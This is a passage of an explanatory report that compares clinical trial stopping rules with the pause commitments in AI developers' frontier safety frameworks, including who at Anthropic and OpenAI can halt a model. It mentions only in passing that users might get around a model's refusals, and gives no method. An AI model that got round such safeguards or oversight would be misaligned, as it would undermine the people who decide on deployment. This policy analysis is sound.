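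Trump accused Pfizer and the FDA of holding back good news until after the election. The change made the test more demanding, because it removed one chance to declare success and required more cases, though its timing does invite suspicion. Pfizer was also still blinded, so this was the kind of redefinition the FDA usually accepts. However, the freeze on testing kept the official count from reaching 32 cases while the companies reconsidered what to do at that point. They told the FDA about the freeze, but the public learned of it only afterwards.

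The vaccine would almost certainly have passed at the first look, at 32 cases. In the final analysis, 8 of 170 cases were among vaccinated people. At that rate, one or two of the 32 cases would have been in the vaccine arm, far below the limit of 6. The companies could therefore have announced the result before the election if they had kept testing and reached 32 cases in time.

An earlier announcement would probably not have brought the vaccine into use much sooner. On October 6 the FDA had asked for safety data covering a median of two months after the final dose, and Pfizer could not supply those until the second half of November. Dropping the interim analysis may therefore have affected the news on election day more than access to the vaccine. It also meant that Pfizer did not have to announce success based on 32 cases to a public that already suspected the vaccine was being rushed.

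### Reviving a drug after a futility stop

Biogen ended its two large trials of aducanumab in March 2019, when the agreed futility calculation predicted that they would fail. The company's shares lost more than a quarter of their value in a day. But stopping limited spending on what looked like a failed drug, so following the rule was in the company's immediate interest.

Seven months later Biogen announced that it would seek approval after all, and its shares rose by about a quarter on the news. The futility analysis had covered about 1,750 patients who could have completed 18 months of treatment by then. Other patients had continued treatment until the stop was announced, and the final data covered nearly 3,300. Patients on the high dose had declined 22 percent less than those on placebo in one trial, EMERGE, and 2 percent more in the other, ENGAGE.

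Biogen had a respectable case for reopening the question. The futility calculation had pooled two trials with opposite results, and Biogen had used its preplanned outcome and main analysis. It argued that more patients in EMERGE than in the other trial had received the full high dose, because many had joined after a protocol change.

But the company made that argument after seeing the unblinded results. Its staff could search for differences between the trials that explained why the favorable one should count, and they had a strong incentive to find them. If ENGAGE had succeeded and EMERGE had failed, they would have looked for reasons to count ENGAGE instead. A difference found this way may be real, as with the early deaths in CHARM, but a new trial normally has to confirm it.

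In November 2020, none of the FDA's outside advisers agreed that EMERGE could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. The agency approved it anyway in June 2021 because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, but required another trial to confirm a benefit. Biogen initially charged $56,000 a year. Medicare, the US health program for older people, declined to pay for the drug outside research studies, and few patients received it. In 2024, Biogen discontinued the drug and ended the confirmatory trial before it could show whether patients benefited.

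Biogen stopped the trials, as its rule required, but the rule did not cover what would happen if the company later disagreed with the calculation. A plan could require a new trial in that case, or at least have an independent group decide how to treat conflicting results before the company's staff saw them.

### Data, costs and detection

The five main cases differ in who knew the results, who paid for the decision, and who could have noticed if a sponsor broke its stopping rule.

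| Case and decision | Who had the key results | Who bore the cost | Who could detect a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTC: continued after Grade III reactions | The research team; the FDA in part, after a delay | Later volunteers | The FDA and ethics boards, if the team reported accurately |
| ILLUMINATE: stopped for harm | The monitoring board | Pfizer | The board, which knew what it had recommended |
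| CONVINCE: closed for business reasons | Not the sponsor | Participants, and doctors who needed the answer | No stopping rule to breach |
| Covid-19 vaccine: first look dropped | The monitoring committee | The public, if the change caused delay | The FDA, and anyone who read the published protocol |
| Aducanumab: stopped, then revived | The monitoring committee, then Biogen | Biogen at first; later patients and those who paid for the drug | The FDA and its advisers |

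Much of the difference between the OTC trial and ILLUMINATE comes from who held the results. If Pfizer had rejected its board's recommendation, it would have struggled to conceal the warning. The OTC researchers judged their own patients' reactions and wrote the reports that the ethics boards relied on. An AI developer that tests its own models is in a position closer to that of the OTC researchers than to Pfizer's.

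Independent data alone would not have been enough, because someone also has to read the data and be willing to act on them. The FDA had a report on the OTC trial's fourth group and did not stop the study. In CONVINCE, the sponsor was blinded to the results as intended, but it still closed the trial because it controlled the budget.

### What the cases cannot prove about motive

The OTC team's conduct fits several explanations. Wilson and his colleagues may have continued because they wanted the money or recognition that success would bring. They may also have been overstretched and confused about which version of the protocol applied, or have believed that the reactions were harmless. Most of these could have been true at once. The team's letters to the ethics boards would look much the same whichever was the main cause. Wilson writes that an investigator with a financial interest can never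 convincingly show that it had no effect.

The comparison with Pfizer cannot isolate the effect of money either, because the trials differed in other ways. ILLUMINATE had a control arm, a monitoring board and a count of deaths, while the OTC trial was small and depended on grading side effects. Pfizer had far more money at stake than Wilson did, and it stopped within hours. If money were the only difference between the two cases, they would suggest that a larger financial stake makes people more careful.

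These cases are also well known because of their outcomes. Investigators examined the OTC trial because a healthy-looking teenager died, and reporters covered torcetrapib because so much money was lost in a weekend. If another team ignored a Grade III reaction and all its patients recovered, there may have been no inspection or record. A company that quietly accepted its board's advice on a minor drug would have attracted little attention.

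Internal documents are sometimes better evidence of motive than conduct is. Two committees of the US House of Representatives obtained Biogen's records and reported in 2022 that the company had set aducanumab's price in the hope of making it one of the biggest drug launches ever. The records are good evidence of what Biogen wanted from the drug, but they don't establish whether its scientists would have interpreted the EMERGE trial differently if the drug had been worth less.

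## How often are trial stopping rules followed, and are early stops right?

Most trials that end early have not crossed a stopping boundary, and most never had one. Famous cases are misleading because people tend to write about trials that had a boundary, a committee and a dispute. The DISCO study avoided this bias by starting from the files of six research ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada, which included unpublished trials.

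### Stops without a matching plan

Stegert, Kasenda and colleagues (2016) followed 894 randomized trials approved between 2000 and 2003 for the DISCO study, reported in *An analysis of protocols and publications*. Of the trial protocols, 289 included a planned interim analysis, 257 a monitoring committee and 153 a stopping rule, meaning a statistical rule or numerical threshold. More than half (509) mentioned none of the three. Many of these trials may not have needed them, since the typical trial planned to enroll 260 people and follow them for six months. Larger and longer trials were more likely to include them.

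Investigators discontinued 249 of the trials, most often because they could not recruit enough patients.

| Reason for stopping | Trials | Had planned an interim analysis for that purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Poor recruitment | 100 | Not applicable |
| Futility | 37 | 4 |
| Harm | 24 | 6 |
| Benefit | 9 | 5 |
| Other or unknown | 79 | Not applicable |

Of the 46 trials that stopped for benefit or futility, 37 did so without a matching plan. The researchers counted a stop as planned only if the reason for it matched the stated purpose of an interim analysis or rule, so the 37 may include teams that looked at their results only when planned. For example, a team that planned to check for benefit, found none and stopped for futility would count as stopping outside its plan. In 24 of the 37 trials, the protocol included an interim analysis or rule, but with a different purpose or no stated purpose.

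The other 13 had no planned interim analysis, so someone apparently ran an unplanned one. An unplanned analysis can still lead to a good decision. *Equipoise lost in pancreatic cancer* (Vora and Bates, 2026) gives the example of CheckMate-066, a melanoma trial in which an unplanned analysis suggested that the new drug, nivolumab, prolonged survival. The committee recommended offering it to the patients on chemotherapy.

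The low number of matches for harm is less worrying, because 11 of the 12 published trials that stopped for harm had run into an unexpected danger, and nobody can set a specific boundary for that. But only 11 of the 24 trials stopped for harm had planned a monitoring committee, the group best placed to notice such a danger.

An early abstract from the same project, *Reporting of interim analyses, stopping rules, and data safety and monitoring boards*, used a stricter test, requiring a matching stopping rule rather than any matching analysis. It found one in only 10 of 250 discontinued trials. Six of the rules concerned harm, three benefit and one futility.

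All these figures describe stops made without a rule. They don't include overrides, in which a trial continued after its results crossed a boundary. Of the DISCO trials that ran to completion, 96 had a stopping rule, but we can't tell from the survey how many crossed it. The protocols also predate most official guidance on monitoring, so stopping rules may be more common now.

### How teams justify stopping for futility

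Walter and colleagues surveyed 52 trials stopped for futility. Most came from a search of papers published between 2010 and 2017, and 18 came from DISCO. In 30 trials, the investigators decided to stop on their monitoring committee's advice. The committee alone decided in three, the sponsor in three and an executive committee in one. Reports of the other 15 trials did not identify who decided.

The researchers found no predefined stopping rule in 30 of the 52 trials. Only about a fifth of the reports said the results had crossed an agreed boundary or met an earlier guideline. Two thirds claimed futility without statistical details, and 11 gave the conditional power, the chance that the trial would still succeed.

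Walter and colleagues calculated conditional power themselves for another 25 trials. If the current trend continued, 23 of these had less than a 15 percent chance of success. But if the treatment worked as well as the designers had assumed, only eight were below 15 percent, and six had a better than even chance.

The researchers conclude that most of the stops were probably reasonable. This conclusion assumes that the current trend in each trial would have continued. The researchers cite some support for that assumption, since earlier research shows that trials usually find much smaller effects than they were designed to detect. However, a team that chooses its assumption after seeing disappointing results can make almost any trial look futile. Writing the assumption into the protocol would prevent this.

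A trial can also go on too long because it has no futility rule. Walter and colleagues describe a simulation based on 33 publicly funded British trials that continued and found no benefit. A single planned analysis, with stopping recommended if conditional power was below 30 percent, could have ended 10 of them early.

### Why obedience is hard to measure

To find out how often committees follow their stopping boundaries, a researcher would need each trial's boundary, the result the committee saw at each interim analysis, and what the committee recommended. The last two are usually in confidential reports.

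Published papers are a poor record of whether trials followed their stopping rules. Of the 515 DISCO trials published in journals, 80 had papers that left out an interim analysis planned in the protocol. *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit*, a 2005 review by Victor Montori of the Mayo Clinic and his colleagues, covered 143 such trials. For 48 of them, the report did not state whether a stopping rule had informed the decision to stop. Overrides are even harder to find, because a trial that runs to its planned end looks normal unless the paper mentions that it crossed a stopping threshold, as CURE's did.

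Ethics committees often aren't told when a trial is discontinued. According to DISCO's main paper, *Prevalence, characteristics, and publication of discontinued randomized trials* (2014), investigators had informed them of only 96 of 253 discontinued trials.

Even a researcher with every document would have to decide what counts as breaking a stopping rule. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, part of the standard guideline for writing protocols, gives an example in which the trial may continue after crossing its boundary for futility or benefit, so a committee that continues such a trial is following its rule.

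Published cancer trials seem to be better planned than the DISCO trials. In 2011 Booth, Ohorodnyk and colleagues reviewed 71 cancer trials that had closed early for benefit. Sixty-five had held a formal interim analysis, and 53 of those reported a stopping rule. But only 47 of the 65 analyses were reported as planned, so in the other 18 trials the teams may have looked at the data first and justified the analysis later.

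### Why early stops exaggerate a benefit

A trial's estimate of benefit rises and falls by chance as data arrive, and it is most likely to cross a stopping boundary when it is too high. In the CHARM trial, an early 24 percent reduction in deaths shrank to 9 percent by the end. If the trial's committee had stopped it early, the published result would have been the higher figure.

A small invented example shows the effect. Suppose a drug truly saves 10 more patients in every hundred than a placebo does, and researchers test it in two equal batches of patients. By luck, each batch shows a benefit of either 5 or 15 per hundred, with equal probability. The rule is to stop if the first batch shows 15. Four trials that follow the odds exactly would turn out like this:

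| Trial | First batch | Second batch | Reported benefit per hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | Not run | 15 |
| B | 15 | Not run | 15 |
| C | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Both trials that stopped early overstate the benefit by half. The two that continued report an average of 7.5, which is too low, because the rule kept only the trials that began badly. The simple average of all four is 11.25. If a reviewer pools the trials and gives the completed ones double weight because they had twice as many patients, the answer is exactly right:

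(15 + 15 + 2 × 10 + 2 × 5) / 6 = 10

The exaggeration is usually worse when a trial stops after few events. If the standard error is 2 / √events, as in the CONVINCE calculation, a trial that stops only when z reaches 3 must show a hazard ratio no higher than

exp(−6 / √events)

This limit is 0.48 after 66 events, 0.65 after 200 and 0.76 after 500. If the drug's true hazard ratio is 0.80, a trial that stops after 66 events will always greatly overstate the benefit, while one that stops after 500 can come close to the true value. The trials in Montori's review had a median of 66 events and a median risk ratio of 0.53.

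### The dispute over STOPIT-2

STOPIT-2 was the largest attempt to measure how much stopping trials early exaggerates treatment effects. Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010) published it as *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*. They compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 that had not, all on the same 63 medical questions. Reviewers who could not see the results judged whether the trials were similar enough to compare.

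For each question, the team divided the relative risk in the trials stopped early by the relative risk in the others. (A relative risk of 0.8 means the treatment reduced the risk by 20 percent.) The average ratio was 0.71, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.77. At that ratio, a 20 percent reduction in the other trials would typically correspond to a 43 percent reduction in the stopped trials. For 39 of the 63 questions, the pooled results of the trials that were not stopped early showed no significant benefit.

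The gap was much larger in trials that stopped after fewer events. The ratio was 0.37 for trials with fewer than 200 events, 0.65 for those with 200 to 500, and 0.88 for those with more than 500. Trials with a formal stopping rule exaggerated the effect less, but after adjustment for the number of events, having a rule made no clear difference. A trial can follow a rule that limits false positives to 5 percent and still stop when its estimate is misleadingly high.

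Several statisticians objected to comparing stopped trials with completed ones. Goodman (2007), in *Stopping at nothing?*, had already argued that the average estimate from all trials with stopping boundaries, including those that never crossed them, differs very little from the truth. In a 2010 letter to *JAMA*, Goodman, Berry and Wittes argued that Bassler and colleagues had in effect sorted trials by their results and then found that the results differed. The invented example supports their argument, because its pooled estimate is unbiased even though its stopped trials report twice the benefit of its completed ones.

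STOPIT-2 had also compared the stopped trials with all trials, including the stopped ones, and found a ratio of 0.85. In their reply to the letters, Guyatt, Bassler and Montori pointed out that this still shows a substantial overestimate. They also doubted that pooling corrects the problem in practice, because journals favor striking results and an apparent success can discourage further trials.

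DISCO offers some support for this concern. All nine of its trials that stopped for benefit appeared as full journal articles, compared with 18 of the 37 that stopped for futility. In the invented example, a reviewer gets the right answer only if trials C and D are run and published.

Part of the gap comes from how the researchers sorted the trials, so the 0.71 is not a measure of the bias that stopping rules cause. But Goodman's average is little help to a doctor relying on a single stopped trial. The two sides agree more about that case. Goodman and his co-authors recommend shrinking an implausibly large estimate toward more typical values. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming, in another of the letters, say that researchers too seldom use the existing methods for adjusting the estimate. Of the 143 trials in Montori's review, 129 reported no such adjustment.

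### Whether cancer trials are an exception

Edward Korn and Boris Freidlin, statisticians at the US National Cancer Institute, worked with Margaret Mooney to follow up trials by the institute's cooperative groups that had stopped early for positive results. Vora and Bates report that in 17 of 18 trials, the effect at the final analysis was similar to, or only modestly smaller than, the effect when the trial stopped. Booth and colleagues similarly found that the first results were confirmed in 22 of the 23 stopped cancer trials that had later reports.

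This is reassuring, but it is an easier test than the one in STOPIT-2. A trial's final analysis includes the data that led to the stop, so its estimate is less likely to differ from the early one than a new trial's would be. The cancer trials in Booth's review had also enrolled 75 percent of their planned patients on average, compared with 63 percent in Montori's, so their early results were less likely to be misleading. Only a third of the trials in Booth's review had any follow-up report.

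Freidlin and Korn also published a simulation in which early stopping made little difference to the estimate when the true effect was large. Bassler and colleagues reply that this doesn't cover treatments with a small effect or none, and that a committee can't know in advance which kind it has. In STOPIT-2, the ratio for cancer and blood disease trials was 0.75, close to the overall figure.

That ratio may be unfair to cancer trials. Korn, Freidlin and Mooney examined STOPIT-2's comparison of trials of trastuzumab, a breast cancer drug. The stopped trials had tested it after surgery, but two of the three comparison trials had tested it in cancer that had already spread. The third, which also tested it after surgery, found a hazard ratio of 0.42, a slightly larger benefit than the 0.48 in the stopped trials that Korn and colleagues examined.

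### When an exaggerated benefit matters

A trial of beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, in surgery patients stopped early in 1999 after only 20 deaths and heart attacks. It seemed to show that the drugs prevented every heart attack and 80 percent of deaths, and guidelines began to recommend them. According to the American College of Physicians article *When trials are cut short, who benefits?*, a completed trial of more than 8,000 patients later found 30 percent fewer heart attacks, but also twice as many disabling strokes and about 30 percent more deaths. The first trial was far too small to rule out such harms, so correcting its estimate of the benefit would not have revealed them.

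In a disease that kills within months, it would be hard to defend Guyatt's statement to ACP that trials should never stop early for benefit. Vora and Bates describe RASolute-302, which compared a new drug, daraxonrasib, with chemotherapy in 500 people whose pancreatic cancer had spread despite earlier treatment. The first interim analysis took place 16 months after the trial opened, when all the patients had already enrolled. Median survival was 13.2 months on daraxonrasib and 6.7 months on chemotherapy, and the patients on chemotherapy had not been allowed to switch to daraxonrasib.

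Vora and Bates ask whether the organizers could have looked sooner. They also warn that the 13.2 months may change, because half the patients had been followed for less than 8.5 months. For these patients, though, the exact figure matters less than whether the drug prolongs life. Goodman likewise told ACP that when a treatment saves lives, it may not matter whether the benefit is 10 percent or 20. The size of the benefit mattered more for the surgical patients, because a stroke could easily outweigh a modest benefit.

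## What have AI developers promised to do at a capability threshold?

The leading AI developers have mostly promised to add safeguards before they release a dangerous model. Fewer have promised to stop training one, and several have reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor is less careful.

A stopping boundary in a trial has a single condition, such as z reaching 3. An AI developer's rule has two, because the developer has to judge both the model and the safeguards around it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, recommend a rule that amounts to this:

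pause if capability ≥ threshold and safeguards < required standard

The developer may keep working if it concludes that the model has not reached the threshold or that the safeguards are good enough. It usually makes both judgments itself, using standards it wrote.

### Four different promises

People use the word "pause" for several actions that have very different effects. A developer that reaches a threshold might promise any of the following:

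- Adding safeguards: the developer continues to train and sell the model, but blocks dangerous requests, watches for misuse or guards the weights more closely.
- Withholding release: the public can't use the model, but the developer can still train it and let its own staff use it. Thieves could still steal the weights, and the model could still do damage inside the company.
- Stopping training: the model becomes no more capable. This is usually the most expensive promise to keep, because competitors can carry on.
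- Withdrawing a released model: the developer cuts off its customers' access. If it has published the weights, it can't do this, because other people already have copies.

### Anthropic from 2023 to 2025

In its first RSP, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the standards for the next AI Safety Level. The policy had separate standards for storing a model and for releasing it. Anthropic had to stop training if its security was too weak, but if it lacked only the safeguards against misuse, it could finish training the model but not release it.

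A model would trigger ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with sources such as search engines and textbooks, or if it showed a limited ability to act on its own. Anthropic scheduled tests for these capabilities much as a trial schedules interim analyses. It would test every three months, and also whenever a model's effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. Testing was supposed to produce a warning while a model still had only a sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the dangerous level. If a model with an effective compute of C produced no warning, the danger should not begin before 6C, so the next test, at 4C, would leave the company time to stop.

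This calculation depended on a forecast, but in October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin, and that its methods could not predict such margins with confidence. It had also finished one round of tests three days late. In the second version of the policy, published that month, it lengthened the interval to six months.

Version 2 contained all four promises. For biological weapons, the threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use such a weapon. A model that reached it needed the ASL-3 safeguards. If Anthropic could not apply them at once, it could use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking the model's answers on some subjects. If those were inadequate, it would withdraw the model and offer a less capable one,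 or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also stop training any model of equal or greater ability until its security met the standard.

The exceptions changed more than the promises did. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". GovAI quotes the policy's example, in which "a clearly bad actor" is developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent, and AI could help prevent it. Under the 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" it, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate.

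The 2023 exception would have applied in a crisis, whereas the 2024 one could apply in ordinary competition. Under the 2024 exception, Anthropic could have relied on a forecast about a rival without showing that the rival had released anything, and it did not promise to stay safer than the rival. One argument for the change was that a company's restraint prevents less harm if a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere. But the exception was in a footnote, and GovAI notes that many people thought the pause commitment was binding and that Anthropic did not correct them.

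Anthropic could also change what ASL-3 required. Originally, its security had to stop all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." Version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a state. The capability threshold stayed the same, but Anthropic now had to do less when a model reached it.

Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in its February 2026 rewrite. It has since added a statement that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but it does not promise to do so.

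### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom. Each company agreed to publish thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. Each also agreed, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

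The signatories promised to stop development and withhold release, with no exception for competitors' behavior. But the commitments were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds, tests and safeguards. A company could comply by setting a threshold so high that it never expected to reach it. How much the promise restricts a company therefore depends on the framework that company wrote afterwards.

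### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The thresholds concern "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each kind has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger. For such a model, OpenAI promises adequate security during development and adequate safeguards before release. A model reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

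OpenAI first runs automated tests. It chooses in advance the score on each test that would suggest a model may have reached a threshold. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, because a determined user might find a way around the refusals. If the scores are inconclusive, it can commission slower studies, such as laboratory experiments or testing by outside experts. Its internal Safety Advisory Group then makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence. The preset scores are therefore closer to the guidelines that clinical trial monitoring committees use than to a binding boundary.

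At a Critical threshold, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, the halt ends once the company has written the standard. Elsewhere, the framework also sets a stricter condition, that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but it doesn't define "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published online, objects that the framework states no level of assurance for the safeguards and so "isn't much of a commitment".

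OpenAI's self-improvement threshold could trigger late. One of its two tests is met when AI has cut the time between model generations to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and kept it there for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would have made fifteen months of progress at the 2024 pace before it had to halt. The other test, a research agent better than any human scientist, could give an earlier warning, but somebody would have to judge when an agent had become that good.

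OpenAI first reached a Critical threshold in 2026, with a model called Astra. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had crossed the cybersecurity threshold. It paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls. On September 1, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had met the threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released Astra two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). A Critical rating therefore does not by itself keep a model off the market.

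OpenAI also has a clause that lets it reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, conclude that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

These conditions are tighter than those in Anthropic's 2024 footnote. They still offer limited protection, because a developer needs few safeguards to stay ahead of a rival that has almost none. The condition about overall risk is also easiest to meet when a rival has already made the world more dangerous. The Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' releases already pose when it judges safeguards in its ordinary decisions.

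OpenAI's framework is weakest on withdrawing a released model. If the company finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are failing, it promises to check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient, but it doesn't promise to take the model offline in the meantime.

A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers much smaller disasters, starting with single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In it, OpenAI says that it does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, and that it has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it.

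OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, announced that the company would revise its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was already under way.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In its first framework, from May 2024, the company said that if a model set off its early-warning tests before safeguards were ready, it would pause further deployment or development, or adopt additional procedures such as more precise tests. It could therefore respond to a warning by testing again instead of stopping. In the February 2025 version, it described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which would work only if other developers provided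 similar protection. Anthropic took a similar position a year later.

Google DeepMind published the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on April 17. It adds Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new version, welcomes the added levels and a stronger security standard, but finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment, with little outside accountability.

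Meta's framework of February 2025 gave plainer instructions. If a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack, Meta promised to stop development and restrict access to a few experts. If the model would help significantly but not make the attack possible, Meta would not release it. It would protect a model in the most dangerous category from theft as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable", so cost could limit the protection.

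Meta's wording also includes "uniquely," so a model might fall below the threshold just because people could already get the same help elsewhere. OpenAI measures biological risk against the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's release cannot change its threshold, although the release may weaken OpenAI's response.

In its August 2025 framework, xAI used numbers. To deploy a model, it wanted the model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about subjects such as biological weapons. Outsiders could check a figure like that more easily than a phrase like "significant help", but it measures how often the model refuses rather than how dangerous its answers would be. It is also less strict than it sounds. If a model answered exactly one in 20 and each question were independent, someone who asked 20 different questions would have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer:

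1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

xAI also said it might temporarily shut a system down if keeping it running would unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe. This addresses withdrawing a system already in use, which most developers say little about, but the word "might" leaves the decision entirely to the company.

### A biological threshold under two policies

The table compares what OpenAI's 2025 framework and Anthropic's policy in effect since February 2026 allow at two points in a hypothetical model's training. At the first point, the model can coach a biology graduate through making a known biological weapon. Later in training, it can help an expert create a new weapon as deadly and contagious as the worst natural agents.

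| Situation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The model can help a novice make a known weapon | Training may continue under High-standard security | Training may continue under ASL-3 protections |
| The company wants to release that model | Allowed once safeguards against misuse meet the High standard | Allowed with ASL-3 protections |
| The model can help an expert create a new weapon | Development must halt until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards | At least ASL-3 protections; no promise to pause |
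| A rival releases a similar model with weak safeguards | OpenAI may reduce its safeguards, on the conditions described above | ASL-3 protections stay; stronger ones depend partly on what rivals do |

At the novice stage, neither company has to stop training if its security is adequate, and both can sell the model once they have protected it against misuse. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may order further studies before it decides whether the model has reached High, and the company does not promise to stop training during those studies.

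The policies differ when the model can help to create a new weapon. OpenAI has to halt, at least until it has specified the safeguards. Anthropic recommends that every developer at this level make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely, but GovAI explains that Anthropic does not commit to doing so alone. Anthropic does promise to keep its ASL-3 protections and to report on the risk. GovAI adds that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not keep those protections.

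On paper, OpenAI now has the stronger stopping rule for the most dangerous biological models. Anthropic's rule has fewer exceptions because Anthropic promises less. Its ASL-3 protections don't depend on what competitors do, whereas OpenAI could reduce its safeguards if a competitor behaved badly enough. Both companies can also change the thresholds that trigger their rules. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to match more closely the danger it had in mind.

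Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, if a model reached the novice stage before ASL-3 safeguards were ready and interim measures were inadequate, the company would have had to withhold the model and stop training similar ones, unless it invoked the exception for competitors.

### Scoring twelve frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organization that assesses AI companies' risk management, compared all twelve published frameworks. They drew up 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each company a percentage score on each criterion and published the quotations and reasoning behind the scores. The overall score is a weighted average, so a company with 50 percent earned half the available credit. It doesn't measure how likely the company is to keep its promises.

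Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best practice in the group on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so developers could improve a great deal by adopting commitments their competitors had already made.

The researchers found many commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like a pause. A company that says it "may consider" pausing can keep that promise without pausing. Most frameworks also did not make clear who had the final decision.

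The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. Aviation and nuclear power had decades of accidents and near misses to learn from, and the researchers accept that vague wording may be sensible while the technology is so uncertain. Scoring also required judgment, so other assessors might have given different marks. Readers can use the published reasons to dispute a particular score, but those reasons don't settle how much each criterion should count.

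A more basic limit is that the researchers scored only written commitments, not how well the promised measures work or whether companies carry them out. A cautious company could score below a careless one that had a better written framework. The scores also apply only to the versions of the frameworks that the researchers read. Anthropic, which came first in December 2025, withdrew its promise to pause two months later.

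## Who can stop a model at an AI company?

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive normally makes the final decision on whether a model goes ahead. Their boards can intervene, but Anthropic's board usually learns of a decision only after it is made. Outside evaluators can publish criticism but cannot delay a model. The European Commission can keep a model off the EU market, but none of the laws discussed below lets an official order a company to stop training one.

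### Anthropic's chain of approval

Since February 2026, Anthropic has explained its decisions in risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report describes the dangers its models pose and the protections in place, and argues whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Under version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, Anthropic handles a report in four steps:

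1. The company's own experts assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Other employees comment on it, and trusted outsiders usually do too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans for development and release can go ahead.
4. They send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

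The trust is a small group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic. The company created it to eventually choose a majority of the board. Neither the trust nor the board votes on an ordinary report.

Anthropic's board and its trust must both approve a report if marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision to continue. Marginal risk is the danger a company's models add to what other developers' models already pose. Suppose a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and Anthropic wanted to release it because a rival's model already gave the same help. Both would have to agree. If the staff concluded instead that the company's safeguards kept the danger low, the chief executive and the officer could approve the release alone.

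The policy doesn't specify who decides whether marginal risk has played a major role. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgment calls on interpreting the policy, so one of the two people whose decision might need approval may also decide whether it does. Executives who want to avoid a vote therefore have a reason to describe the danger as low. According to GovAI, the old policy had a similar fault, because crossing a threshold could bring expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare one crossed. The new policy partly remedies this, since at least 200 employees see the full report and could object that its argument really depends on what rivals are doing.

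Anthropic makes many decisions about its models between risk reports. When it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than earlier ones, it publishes a separate analysis of the risks. If it is using a model only internally, it has 30 days to publish this analysis after determining that the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The next risk report evaluates whether the decision to use the model was reasonable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also describes a review before internal use begins and includes an assessment of the report by Claude, Anthropic's own model.

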